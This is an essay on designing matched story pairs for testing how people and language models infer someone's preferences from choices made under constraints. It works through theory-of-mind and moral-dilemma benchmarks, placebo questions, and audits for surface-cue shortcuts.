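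The unseen version can therefore show how a system fails. On a scale where 100 means Noor certainly prefers almond milk, a rating near 90 suggests that the system overlooked what she knew. A rating near 50 suggests that it accounted for her mistake but did not treat her choice as evidence, and a rating near 10 suggests that it inferred what she was trying to do. If the writer only wants to remove the evidence, the oat milk should be somewhere Noor can't see it, as with the coffee pot behind Ana's urn.

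The sentence about what Noor saw has to settle what she knew. Let b be the probability, in the reader's mind, that she knows the left pitcher now holds almond milk. Then:

P(takes left | prefers almond) = 0.9 × b + 0.1 × (1 − b)

P(takes left | prefers oat) = 0.1 × b + 0.9 × (1 − b)

The two lines add up to 1, so for an observer with no initial view the first line is also the posterior probability that she prefers almond milk. This probability is 0.9 when b is 1 and 0.1 when b is 0. If the text reveals only that Noor was nearby, b may be about 0.5, which makes the posterior about 0.5 too. The reader then learns nothing from her choice, although the writer thought it was informative.

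*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge such clues, using 100 BigToM stories and 120 from a similar benchmark. In its version of the barista story, Noor either tastes almond-flavoured foam or sees a nearby carton labelled "almond milk". Only the taste is enough for her to conclude that the pitcher holds almond milk.

Three language models wrote the clues, and three people then judged whether each clue justified a change of belief. The judges first practised on 100 items with feedback. Their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.74 and 0.78. The final set has 2,415 items, and 477 of them contain a clue that is relevant but insufficient. The judges initially disagreed about 147 of those 477 and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

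Within each of 138 groups of items, the story, the first belief, the event and the sense involved were the same. The models correctly judged both a sufficient clue and an insufficient one in only 26.7% of pairs. When they failed, it was usually because they accepted too much as proof. The models tested did not include the leading commercial models of 2026. A preference test should therefore use only clues that human judges agree on from the start. Otherwise a system may misjudge Noor's preference only because it misjudged what she knew.

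### A park that closes anyway

In OffTheRails the act stays the same and the alternatives change, which is closer to a test of availability. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, created 50 scenarios in which someone's action leads to both a harm and a benefit. Each has eight versions, for a total of 400 items. The versions come from three distinctions:

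- The harm is either a means to the benefit or a side effect.
- The harm is either evitable, so that the person could have prevented it, or inevitable.
- The person either causes the harm (a commission) or fails to stop it (an omission).

One scenario features another Noor, this time an architect. Its evitable and inevitable versions have the following structure:

| Part | Evitable | Inevitable |
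|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Noor can renovate a city park. | Same |
| Benefit | Some of the park's facilities improve. | Same |
| Harm | Residents lose the park for a while and are disappointed. | Same |
| If Noor does not renovate | The harm does not happen. | The harm still happens, because of a city mandate for construction. |
| Action | Noor renovates the park. | Same |

Only the fourth row differs. In the evitable version, someone who cared a great deal about keeping the park open would have left it alone, so Noor's decision suggests that she cares more about the new facilities. In the inevitable version, even that person has little reason to refuse, because the park will close anyway.

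The mandate removes the alternative, but readers could also take it as an order to Noor, which would add pressure, or as a sign that the city approves of the work. In the evitable version, as Fränken and his co-authors acknowledge, readers may suspect that someone else would renovate the park if Noor did not, which would make the harm inevitable after all. The inevitable version is also longer, because only it gives a reason.

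A single change deals with all three problems. The writer can give a reason in both versions and leave out the authorities:

- Evitable: "If Noor does not renovate the park, it will stay open, because no other work is due there this year."
- Inevitable: "If Noor does not renovate the park, it will still close, because some other work is due there this year."

The distinction between means and side effects caused more trouble, because GPT-4 could not reliably keep them apart when it wrote both at once. The team therefore split the process into two steps. In the first, separate requests produced a scenario in which the harm was a means and one in which it was a side effect. The second added the evitable and inevitable versions and the commissions and omissions. People had to supervise only the first step, since each approved scenario led to four versions.

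Even so, the park scenario is a doubtful example of harm as a means. In the classic cases, the harm itself produces the benefit, as when someone stops a runaway trolley by pushing a person in front of it. The residents' disappointment doesn't improve the park. The text contains the phrase "as a means to", but the disappointment looks more like a side effect. A program that searched for the phrase would approve an item that a careful reader might reject.

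### Matching the ingredients before the main study

Fränken and his co-authors had found that a severe harm can overshadow everything else in a dilemma, so they had GPT-4 write a mild and a severe version of each harm, paired with a mildly good and a very good outcome. Then they checked whether people agreed with these labels.

Eighty participants rated single sentences from ten of the scenarios on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). They saw only the opportunity for action and one consequence. Severe harms scored 1.42 points lower than mild ones, and very good outcomes scored 0.69 points higher than mildly good ones. Whether the harm was a means or a side effect made no reliable difference, so neither kind of scenario was simply worse than the other.

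The step from mild to severe harm was about twice as large as the step from mild to large benefit, so the severe dilemmas were less balanced than their labels suggested. The main study used only the mild dilemmas. These comparisons do not directly test for a stricter kind of matching, in which a mild harm is as bad as a mild benefit is good.

For a preference test, the most important thing to rate in advance is how popular the two options are. Before any version contains a choice, a separate group can read the context and estimate how many people out of 100 would prefer each option. The table gives the constraint effect for an ideal observer when the other option is missing, using the same assumptions as for Ana:

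| Share of people who prefer the chosen option | Free choice | Alternative missing | Constraint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

A model that writes 200 stories will not make the options equally popular in all of them. If the choices are one-sided in the stories about availability but not in the stories about pressure, readers will seem to neglect availability. The researcher can discard stories in which an option's popularity falls outside a range such as 40% to 60%.

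In the main study, 100 other participants each read 16 items. They rated how morally permissible the action was and whether the person had intended the harm. Each figure in the next table is the average rating for the first kind of item minus the average for the second.

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Evitable minus inevitable | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
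| Commission minus omission | +0.08 | +0.03 |

Evitability had the largest effect on both questions. The intention result is more relevant here because it shows that readers of generated stories infer different intentions when only the alternative changes. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same pattern for evitability and for means. However, they often gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating when asked about intention, so their ratings varied less than people's.

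The researchers predicted that people would judge commissions more harshly than omissions, but people judged commissions slightly more permissible, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.15. The way the items were built may explain this. In the omission version, Noor's colleague has the opportunity to renovate the park, and Noor does not prevent it. The comparison therefore changes who does the renovating as well as whether Noor acts. Fränken and colleagues suggest that adding another person may have altered readers' intuitions.

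The effects were weak overall. OffTheRails suggests this is partly because its scenarios were more varied and open-ended than the usual dilemmas. The design could also have contributed. Each participant rated 16 items from ten scenarios, so they must have seen some scenarios more than once and may have remembered their earlier ratings or compared the versions.

### Checking facts before prose

A template ensures that two versions share every sentence except those meant to differ. But the shared sentences may not make sense together, and the differing ones may change more than the intended condition. Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 check for these faults at several stages.

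The earliest check covers the facts, before any story is written. The workflow in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (2026) changes one variable in a causal model, then updates only the variables that depend on it. It records what changed and what stayed the same in a ledger and generates the text from the ledger. Fixed rules compare the text with the ledger and flag causal claims that the causal model does not support. Finally, researchers read the story to see whether it sounds natural.

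For Noor's coffee, the ledger would record which milk is in each pitcher, what she believes about each, which pitcher she takes and which milk ends up in her cup. Only her belief should differ between the versions. If her awareness of the swap also changed which pitcher she took, that change would appear in the ledger before anyone polished the prose. The record is also worth keeping with the finished item. The generator of moral dilemmas in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) stores the value of every controlled variable in a file alongside each item, so researchers can later sort results by any of them.

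Another check is whether the story contains the right causal links. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), a language model writes a patient's story of 500 to 700 words from a causal graph. For each link in the graph, a validator requires a paragraph that mentions both ends and conveys that one influences the other. If a link is missing, the story goes back for repair. Most stories pass at the first attempt, but the same language model writes and validates them, so it may miss its own errors.

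A matched pair can fail even if every intended link is present, because readers may infer an unintended one. The benchmark *CausalDS* (2026) addresses this with prompts that list which pairs of variables must be plausibly connected and which must have no direct causal connection. Separate model sessions choose the variables, audit them, write the story and verify it. Variables that fail the audit are sent back with a list of violations.

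For Ana, the forbidden list would include any link between the manager's order and the quality of the coffee. A model can flag the obvious cases, but finding out whether human readers make the connection requires asking them.

### Who should write the sentences?

A language model writes natural prose but does not always follow the outline. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) had GPT-4 write stories from a precise plan of who moves where and when, with 30 attempts at each setting, and the stories often departed from it. Their program, StorySim, therefore works out the events symbolically and turns each one into a sentence with a fixed pattern, such as "Alice enters room_2."

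Twelve students, who each read 50 of these stories, answered 96% of the questions correctly, so the plain style did not hinder people. Paraphrasing the stories with a language model also made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy in most comparisons. A writer can therefore start with plain, exact sentences and add more natural ones later, checking that the answers stay the same.

StorySim can also produce a task about preferences, but not the kind needed here. In the printed example, visitors walk around a gallery, and none of them makes a choice that could have been constrained. One visitor asks Kevin how anyone could like the painting in front of them, and the reader must say who, from Kevin's point of view, probably doesn't enjoy paintings. The answer comes from a remark, so the story tests whether the reader can follow who said what to whom.

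Fixed patterns also let researchers vary the objects in a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) uses the same narratives with ordinary objects, invented words and objects that make no sense in the setting. If a model can follow the story only when the objects are familiar, it is relying on what usually happens. In a preference test, invented drinks would prevent readers from assuming that most people like one better. However, the study's human baseline used only the ordinary version. A preference test would need human ratings for the invented drinks too, because people may be reluctant to attribute a taste for something they have never heard of.

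Some researchers instead have a model rewrite finished stories. The prompts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) limit each change to about 10% of the text. This keeps the wording similar, but changing one word can still alter what a character knew.

### Checking the pair, then asking people

A comparison between two stories can be unsound even when each story is faultless. *What-If World* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that simulate physical scenes, contains 319 pairs of descriptions in which one variable changes, such as how hard a car brakes. Three people had to agree on each pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro was then given both descriptions and the name of the variable, and judged whether anything else differed. The check allowed harmless paraphrases but not a second causal factor.

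This check is easy to adopt. A reviewer who did not write the story about Noor's coffee would read both versions, along with the intended variable, "whether Noor knows that the pitchers have changed places", and list every other difference. A second reviewer could read the pair without being told the variable and try to guess it. If the guess is "whether Noor is paying attention to her work", the wording should be rechecked.

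A stronger test is possible when a computer can run the scenario. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), a simulated agent carries out a successful series of actions. The researchers then move, swap or block the object it needs and replay the same actions. They keep the new version only if the actions fail for the intended reason. This follows the principle of the matched pair, except that the outcome must change instead of staying the same.

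Nobody can run Noor's coffee shop this way, but asking readers factual questions is a reasonable substitute. Each reader sees one version, then says which milk is in her cup, which milk she thought she was pouring, and whether she could have taken the other. Only the second answer should differ between versions. If more than a few readers get a question wrong, the writer should fix the story before anyone rates a preference.

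Human effort is best spent on three tasks. The first is reading the filled templates, because one correction there fixes every version. The second is having people who don't know what the study predicts rate the ingredients. The third is reading the assembled versions, because a fault like Naveen's power cut appears only when the sentences are combined.

The last check must include the hardest versions. The participants who rated BigToM's quality saw only forward belief items, not the backward belief items that people later found hardest to answer. One printed example shows why this matters. A neighbour replaces the package on a teacher's doorstep with another, and the teacher then "retrieves the original package with the book". The question is what she believes "the package" contains, and the official answer is a scarf. A reader who thinks of the package in her hands will say a book and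 be marked wrong because of a fault in the story.

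## The country called a democracy: one added fact that changes other beliefs

A template can ensure that two versions of a story differ in only one sentence, but readers may still draw several conclusions from that sentence. Political scientists met this problem when studying the democratic peace, the observation that democracies rarely go to war with each other. In a typical experiment, some people read about a threatening country that is a democracy, others read about one that is not, and everyone says whether they would support attacking it. If support is lower for attacking the democracy, people may be reluctant to fight a country because it is a democracy, or because they assume a democracy is richer or friendlier.

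Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey measured these other beliefs in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018). They gave 3,080 Americans a scenario in which a country is six months away from its first nuclear bomb and refuses to stop. The country was described as either a democracy or not a democracy, and in the basic version nothing else varied. Participants answered ten questions about the country's background, including its region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. Most of the questions asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, so that a recent change of government could not explain the answers.

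The two groups answered all ten questions differently. Participants who read about a democracy thought the country was more likely to be wealthy, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States, and less likely to have large oil reserves. Any of these beliefs could have affected their support for an attack.

Dafoe and his co-authors explain the pattern with what they call a realistic Bayesian reader, who knows roughly which features go together in the real world and updates accordingly. Military spending fits this account because it has no clear relationship with democracy in real data, and beliefs about it differed least.

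### Information equivalence, formally

Let Z be the version a reader sees, D the reader's belief about the manipulated condition, B the reader's beliefs about the background, and Y the reader's answer. Two versions are information equivalent if

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every reader.

The researcher controls only the words, Z, but wants to know the effect of the belief, D, on the answer, Y. Statisticians call Z an instrument. The method requires that Z affect Y only through D. This condition is the exclusion restriction, and the words violate it if they also change other beliefs, B, that affect the answer.

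If the restriction holds, researchers assign versions at random, and the wording never pushes anyone's belief the wrong way, then

effect of D on Y = change in average Y ÷ change in average D.

Suppose the average rating of Ana's preference for tea falls by 34 points when readers learn that the coffee has run out, and the share who believe that she could not have had coffee rises from 5% to 90%. Among readers whose belief the wording changed, that belief lowers the average rating by 34 ÷ 0.85 = 40 points. If the same sentence also makes readers think that coffee is popular, the 34-point fall combines the effects of two beliefs, and the division no longer isolates either.

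Measuring D as well as Y is worthwhile because other details can change what the key words mean. *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2015), an earlier draft of the same study, converted readers' views of the government to a scale from −10 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic). The researchers expected the two basic descriptions to differ by 8 to 11 points, but the difference was only 5.5. Readers picturing a country that defiantly builds nuclear weapons did not imagine a democracy like Belgium.

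Each reader sees only one version, so researchers can't check information equivalence for an individual. They can instead compare the two groups' average answers to a placebo question, which is about something the manipulated condition could not have changed. A good placebo question is also about something that readers are likely to infer from the wording and that would affect their main answer. Dafoe and colleagues left out population size because it has little to do with democracy, so equal answers would have been weak evidence of information equivalence.

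### Stating details and letting chance decide

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to state some background details: the country's alliance and trade with the United States, and its military strength. The second was to embed a natural experiment, writing the story so that chance brings about the condition. The country was a fragile democracy when an officer shot its president. The bullet either hit him in the head and the army took over, or hit him in the shoulder and democracy survived. Where the bullet landed gives no information about the country's religion or oil.

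| Scenario | Background beliefs that differed between democracy and non-democracy |
|---|---|
| Basic | All ten |
| With stated details | Region, wealth, religion, race and oil by large amounts; alliance, trade, joint military exercises and investment by less |
| With the assassination attempt | Region, religion and race, by less than in the other scenarios |

Stating details therefore helped with those details and closely related ones, but not with others. A request to treat the situation as general, rather than about a country in the news, made no noticeable difference.

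Participants were less willing to attack a democracy in all three scenarios, so the original conclusion held. The effect was slightly larger in the scenario with the assassination attempt. A result can be right even when background beliefs are unequal, but it would have been hard to know that this one was without the third scenario.

Adding details can also make matters worse. Democracies are less likely to have a Muslim majority, and this relationship is stronger in the Middle East (a correlation of −0.67) than in the world as a whole (−0.47). A writer who sets the story in the Middle East to hold the region constant will therefore strengthen what readers infer about religion. Similarly, if the text adds that Ana has worked in the office for ten years, readers can no longer explain her ignorance of the coffee by her being new, so they are more likely to think she is inattentive. If the writer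 keeps adding details, readers will eventually find the situation implausible.

Even when a scenario assigns the added fact by chance, it can change readers' other beliefs, as a study of childcare and promotion shows. Readers who learned that a firm subsidised childcare also thought better of it as an employer in other respects. In another version, the firm ran a free day-care centre and allocated places by lottery, and the reader either won or lost. The lottery reduced the differences in belief but did not remove them. The text did not state the odds, so losers may have suspected that the firm offered only a few places as a publicity stunt, while winners may have assumed that it offered many.

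An accident worked better in a story about a confrontation between Chinese and American planes. Readers saw more hostile intent when China shot down the American plane than when it did not. They saw about as much hostile intent when the planes collided as when they narrowly missed each other.

The chance event in the story can also affect readers directly. A president who survives a shooting may attract sympathy, which would reduce support for an attack on his country. Dafoe and his co-authors therefore wrote a second story in which the target was a dictator, so that his survival kept the country undemocratic. The results were similar, which makes sympathy an unlikely explanation. The researchers acknowledge that a result from such a story applies only to the kind of country it describes, but argue that this is also true of the other scenarios.

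### What Ana's constraints give away

"The coffee had run out" suggests that coffee is popular. "Ana did not know about the coffee" suggests that she is new or inattentive, and "her manager told her to take tea" suggests a harsh workplace.

Ana being new or inattentive makes no difference in itself to an ideal observer, but readers may reason that anyone keen on coffee would have found it. A harsh workplace makes obedience more likely, so readers will discount the choice more than the writer intended. An order can also imply that Ana would otherwise have taken coffee, because managers rarely order people to do what they were already going to do.

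The next table shows what happens if each of these inferences moves the observer's prior by 0.10. As before, the free-choice rating is 0.90, and the order has a 50% chance of overriding Ana's preference.

| Constraint | Unintended inference | Prior that she prefers tea | Rating | Constraint effect | Effect without the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee ran out | Coffee is popular | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
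| Coffee unnoticed | A coffee lover would have found it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Manager's order | She would have taken coffee | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

These readers understood both availability and knowledge perfectly, but a researcher who saw effects of 0.50 and 0.30 would probably conclude that readers are better at understanding availability.

In the following versions, chance decides whether there is a constraint. Only the words in square brackets differ within a pair, and each story ends with Ana taking tea.

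- Availability: "Each day at half past ten, a computer decides at random whether to clean the coffee machine. The chance is one in two, and cleaning lasts until noon. At eleven, Ana saw that the machine was [ready to use / being cleaned]."
- Knowledge: "From today the canteen has coffee as well as tea, but keeps it behind the counter. The only notice is on a screen by the door, which switches every thirty seconds between the new coffee and the weather forecast. Ana read the screen as she came in. It was showing [the coffee / the forecast]."
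- Pressure: "To even out the queues, the manager has everyone draw a card before the break and expects them to follow it. A third of the cards say 'tea', a third 'coffee' and a third 'either'. Ana drew a card that said ['either' / 'tea']."

Both readers in a pair learn about the same canteen and odds. Whichever card Ana draws, she reads the screen, so she seems equally attentive, and the manager is equally strict. The "coffee" cards make readers less likely to suspect that something is wrong with the coffee.

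The writer has to measure the free-choice baseline and the strength of the pressure again for these stories, instead of relying on the measurements from the plain ones. Some coffee drinkers might stick to tea on the first day that coffee is available, which would weaken the evidence in the baseline. A card from a shuffled pack is also milder pressure than a manager who singles Ana out.

### Placebo questions for a story about a choice

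Placebo questions need extra care when the story contains a choice, because the answers can differ between versions even if the wording leaked nothing. Suppose the researcher asks how often Ana drank coffee last month. Readers told that she chose tea freely should give a lower number than readers told that she took it because there was no coffee, since only the free choice is evidence about her taste.

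The solution, as when calibrating pressure, is to stop the story just before Ana chooses and use a separate group of readers. The most useful question is then the simplest one, "Which drink does Ana prefer?" With no choice to learn from, the answer should be the same in both versions, and any difference is a leak in exactly the belief that matters. Further questions can help to find the source:

| Condition | Placebo questions |
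|---|---|
| Availability | Out of 100 people who used this canteen last month, how many usually took coffee? How good was the coffee? |
| Knowledge | How long has Ana worked here? How observant is she in general? |
| Pressure | How strict was the manager last month? How well did she and Ana get on? How good was the coffee? |

"How free does Ana feel to take coffee?" is not a placebo question, because the order is supposed to change the answer.

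A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the versions are equivalent, especially in a small sample. It is better to decide in advance how large a leak would matter. If the threshold is 5 points on a 100-point scale and answers typically lie 20 points from the average, about 125 readers per version give a margin of error of 5 points on the difference. Averages can also hide leaks that cancel out, for example if some readers take an empty coffee pot as a sign that coffee is popular and others as a sign that hardly anyone wants it.

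Plain stories that pass this check don't need to be replaced with more elaborate ones. If the stories change only one belief they weren't meant to change, stating that belief may be enough, as in "About half the people here take tea and half take coffee."

### When the reader is a language model

Language models also fill in details that a text leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini play a customer in a grocery shop. They varied the price of each of 40 products from zero to twice its normal level. When the current price was higher, the model gave a higher figure for what the customer had paid last time, although today's price cannot change a past one. It also assumed that a competing product cost more.

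As the price increased, simulated purchases implausibly rose before falling, whereas purchases in a survey of about 1,000 Americans declined in the usual way. Gui and Toubia attribute the simulated pattern to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $5" can mean that a researcher set the price or that a shop happened to charge it, and in the second case the price is evidence about the shop. "The coffee had run out" is ambiguous in the same way.

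Stating more details had mixed results here too. Demographic details about the customer brought the simulated purchases closer to the human ones. But when the prompt for Coca-Cola gave a competing product's price, simulated customers bought the Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and otherwise refused. Real shoppers pay less attention to such comparisons. Stating a detail can therefore remove an unwanted inference but also make that detail too important. This is a reason to keep the sentence about the popularity of tea and coffee short and identical in every version.

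Telling the model that the price was random worked better. It reduced the average error in the predicted purchase probability from 0.53 to 0.40 for GPT-4o mini, and it helped with every other model tested. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour. The two prompts are not a matched pair, so some of the improvement may come from the new role.

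*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, found related shifts in newer models. The researchers had six models play people of a given age and sex. In one experiment, each simulated person read a statement for or against making border security a priority. The researchers then asked placebo questions, which they call negative control outcomes, about traits such as race, citizenship and political party. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could influence another.

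They measured the shift with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. If 30% of simulated people are Republicans after one statement and 50% after the other, and everyone else is a Democrat, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.2. Because of random variation, the distance is above zero even between two batches of answers to the same prompt, so a researcher should compare the measured shift with that baseline.

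Lin and colleagues found substantial distances in the survey experiment for all six models. Adding region, income, education and marital status to the description increased the shift in several of them, while adding details closely related to immigration reduced it. Some of their placebo questions are open to dispute. For example, a statement about national security could not change anyone's race, but it could change how much priority a real person gives to terrorism.

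In both studies the model plays the person who answers, so a shift changes who is answering. In a test about Ana, the model judges someone else, which is closer to the position of Dafoe's readers, and a shift changes only what it assumes about her and the canteen. Neither study tested this case, but a model that assumes last month's price was higher because today's is higher could well assume that coffee is more popular because the pot is empty.

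Both people and the model should therefore answer the placebo questions, with the story again stopping before the choice. Suppose people start at 0.50 for tea after reading that the coffee has run out, and the model starts at 0.40 because it assumes that coffee is popular. Constraint effects of 0.40 for people and 0.50 for the model would then both be correct, and the difference would not reflect how well either understands constraints. The chance-based stories should help because they make clear that the constraint was random, much as Gui and Toubia's second prompt did for the price, without giving the model a new role.

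### A wrong belief or a reaction to a word

A system might also lower its rating whenever "run out" appears, without forming any belief about the coffee. Placebo questions alone can't reliably distinguish this fault from a mistaken belief, because a system may work out how popular coffee is only when asked about it, and not when it rates Ana's preference.

Two additions to the free-choice baseline help distinguish a system that has only a mistaken belief from one that reacts to the words "had run out". "The biscuits had run out" contains those words but has little to do with the popularity of coffee. "The coffee had run out the day before, but today there was plenty" contains them and also suggests that coffee is popular. A system with only the mistaken belief should respond just to the coffee sentence, while one that reacts to the words should respond to both.

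The size of the change also helps show its cause. If the coffee sentence lowers the prior for tea from 0.50 to 0.40, an ideal observer's rating after Ana's free choice falls only from 0.90 to 0.86. A fall to 0.50 would be far too large for the lower prior to explain. The writer can correct a mistaken belief by changing the story, but a reaction to the words themselves is a fault in the system, and the test should report it.

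## Benchmarks that can be solved from surface cues

A system that only reacts to the words "had run out" can do well on a test if those words appear in every story where the constraint matters and in no others. Some well-known benchmarks have this kind of weakness. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) audited eight benchmarks of reasoning about other minds and concluded that ExploreToM, FANToM, Hi-ToM and ToMi have serious shortcuts. The other four, OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM, passed. The audit did not cover BigToM.

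### Rules that a program can follow

Hi-ToM is the clearest example of a benchmark that can be solved from surface cues. In its stories, people come and go while someone moves an object, and the questions ask what one person thinks another believes, such as "Where does Nathan think that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are?" The answer is nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the question, here Nathan, left the scene, so the question can usually be answered without working out what each person saw. This rule alone gives the right answer to 95% of questions overall and 99% of those involving three or four people.

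Zhong and colleagues became suspicious when a model they had trained on Hi-ToM did better on the harder questions. It scored over 95% on questions with three or four people, but 89.5% on those with one or two. They found the rule by hand and then designed a more systematic search:

1. They give a language model a small sample of items with their answers, balanced across question types, and ask it to propose shortcuts, such as "choose the last place mentioned".
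2. They turn each proposal into a short program that involves no learning.
3. They run the program on items that were not in the sample. The baseline is random guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever does better.
4. They accept the rule as a shortcut if its accuracy beats the baseline by at least 0.2 and chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.05).

They repeat the search three times. The table shows the main rules they report for the other three benchmarks.

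| Benchmark | Rule | Accuracy where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | If the question asks "in which room", give the only or most prominent room | 98% |
| ExploreToM | If it asks about a container, give the last one mentioned | 72% |
| FANToM | If it asks whether someone knows something, say yes if the person's name is in the excerpt | 85% |
| FANToM | If one of two options contains "does not provide", choose the other | 100% |
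| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", give the last container | 100% |
| ToMi | If it contains "beginning", give the first container | 98% |

Some of these rules undermine a benchmark more than others. The correct answer to "Where is the apple really?" is the apple's final location, so a program that gives the last container has answered the question as intended. The two ToMi rules together reach 75%, so much of ToMi can be answered without thinking about beliefs, but this doesn't show that its belief questions can be answered with a shortcut. A test about Ana will also include factual questions, such as whether there was any coffee, and the researcher should report those results separately from the preference ratings.

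The second FANToM rule is more worrying, because an option that is always wrong adds nothing to the test. A test that offers "cannot tell" should include some stories where most people choose it and some where few do.

Zhong and colleagues also found that questions that only require tracking what happened were more prone to shortcuts than questions about intentions. A question about Ana's preference is more like a question about intentions, but the answer depends on whether she could have had coffee, which a reader can track. If one word reveals whether she could, the preference question becomes easy too.

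A model trained on such items learns the shortcut. Training on ExploreToM raised a small model's accuracy on that benchmark from 49.5% to between 93% and 96%, depending on the training method, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 38.5% to about 32%. Hi-ToM is also one of the faulty benchmarks, so the fall is weak evidence that the model reasoned worse, but it does show that the training helped little outside ExploreToM.

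### How much one word gives away

The second part of the audit measures surface features directly, so nobody has to think of a rule first. It uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a feature Z and an answer Y, the formula is

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) × log₂ [p(z, y) ÷ (p(z) × p(y))]

where the sum runs over every combination of feature and answer. Dividing the result by the total uncertainty about Y gives a score from 0 (the feature reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals the answer completely). Zhong and colleagues calculate this for features such as the length of an option and its overlap with the story, average the scores, and flag a benchmark if the average is 0.15 or more.

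Suppose a test has 50 constrained and 50 free-choice stories, and the word "only" appears in 40 of the constrained stories and 10 of the free-choice ones. Before reading a story, a system has one bit of uncertainty about which kind it is. If "only" appears, the chance that the story is constrained rises to 80%, and if it doesn't, the chance that the story is free-choice rises to 80%, so 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain either way. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. Dividing by the initial uncertainty of one bit gives 0.28, well above the threshold.

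But 0.28 is the score for one feature. Averaging it with three features that score zero gives 0.07, and the test passes. Reporting the highest score as well as the average is safer.

The two parts of the audit can also disagree, as the following counts show.

| Constrained stories with "only" | Free stories with "only" | Mutual information | Accuracy of the best rule using "only" |
|---|---|---|---|
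| 40 | 10 | 0.28 | 80% |
| 35 | 15 | 0.12 | 70% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 60% |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 50% |

In the second row, the word passes the mutual information test but fails as a classification rule, because its 70% accuracy is 20 percentage points above the 50% baseline. In the third row it passes both tests, even though every story that contains "only" is constrained. A writer should therefore also list every word that appears in just one kind of story, however rare the word is.

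The threshold of 0.15 is a convention. *Competency Problems* (2021) takes the much stricter view that all correlations between simple features and correct answers are spurious in any language-understanding task. By that standard the only acceptable score is zero, although the paper concedes that such data is hard to collect. In a small test of 20 stories, a common word unrelated to the answer will also reach 0.15 by chance about one time in twenty, so a search through a hundred such words would flag around five.

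### Why balancing the words is not enough

To remove the cue, the writer first finds the sentences that contain "only". If most of the constrained stories say "There was only tea", the writer can change this to "The coffee had run out". That leaves "only" in ten free stories and no constrained ones, so it now predicts the opposite answer. The writer therefore also removes it from those ten, then adds "Ana had only ten minutes for her break" to both versions of every story. The word now appears in 50 constrained and 50 free stories, and its mutual information with the answer is zero.

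However, "run out" now appears in all the constrained stories that used to say "only" and in none of the free ones, so the writer has replaced one cue with another.

In matched pairs, any sentence that both versions share appears equally often with each answer, so it can't predict the answer. Ana's name, the canteen and the ten-minute break are therefore harmless. Any surface cue has to be in the part that differs, and every pair needs that part because it creates the constraint.

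A writer can get surprisingly far by rearranging the same words:

- Constrained: "The coffee had run out, but the biscuits had not."
- Free: "The biscuits had run out, but the coffee had not."

Both sentences contain the same words equally often, so no single word helps predict the answer. A system can still get both versions right by looking for the phrase "coffee had run out", without considering what Ana could have taken. The test needs a story that contains this phrase even though Ana could have had coffee.

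### Non-binding controls

A manager's order that comes after Ana has sat down with her tea is a non-binding control for pressure, because it can't have affected her choice. The other two constraints can have one as well:

- Availability: the coffee had run out, but the canteen restocked it before Ana came.
- Knowledge: Ana had not known about the coffee until a colleague told her, just before she took her tea.

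Someone who follows the events should rate Ana's preference for tea about as highly as in the free-choice baseline. A system that reacts to the words will lower its rating as if the constraint had applied. The table shows how three kinds of reader would rate the availability stories out of 100.

| Story | Follows the events | Reacts to the words | Ignores constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee was there all along | 90 | 90 | 90 |
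| Coffee ran out, restocked before Ana came | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Coffee ran out, not restocked in time | 50 | 50 | 90 |

The control divides the constraint effect into two parts:

constraint effect = (baseline − control) + (control − constrained version)

The first two readers both have a constraint effect of 40, so an ordinary matched pair could not distinguish them. The first part is 0 and the second is 40 for the reader who follows the events, and these values are reversed for the reader who reacts to the words. Real systems will often fall in between. For example, a control rating of 75 would mean that 15 of the 40 points came from the words.

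A small first part isn't always a fault, because the empty pot may suggest that coffee is popular. People's ratings of the same control show how large this part should be.

The control can have cues of its own. If "restocked" appears only in stories where Ana had a free choice, a system can learn that "run out" means constrained unless "restocked" follows. The solution is to use the same words in the constrained version and let the timing decide:

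- Availability: "The coffee ran out at ten, and the canteen restocked it at half past [ten / eleven]. At eleven, Ana took tea."
- Knowledge: "The canteen had started serving coffee, but Ana did not know this until a colleague told her at half past [ten / eleven]. At eleven, Ana took tea."
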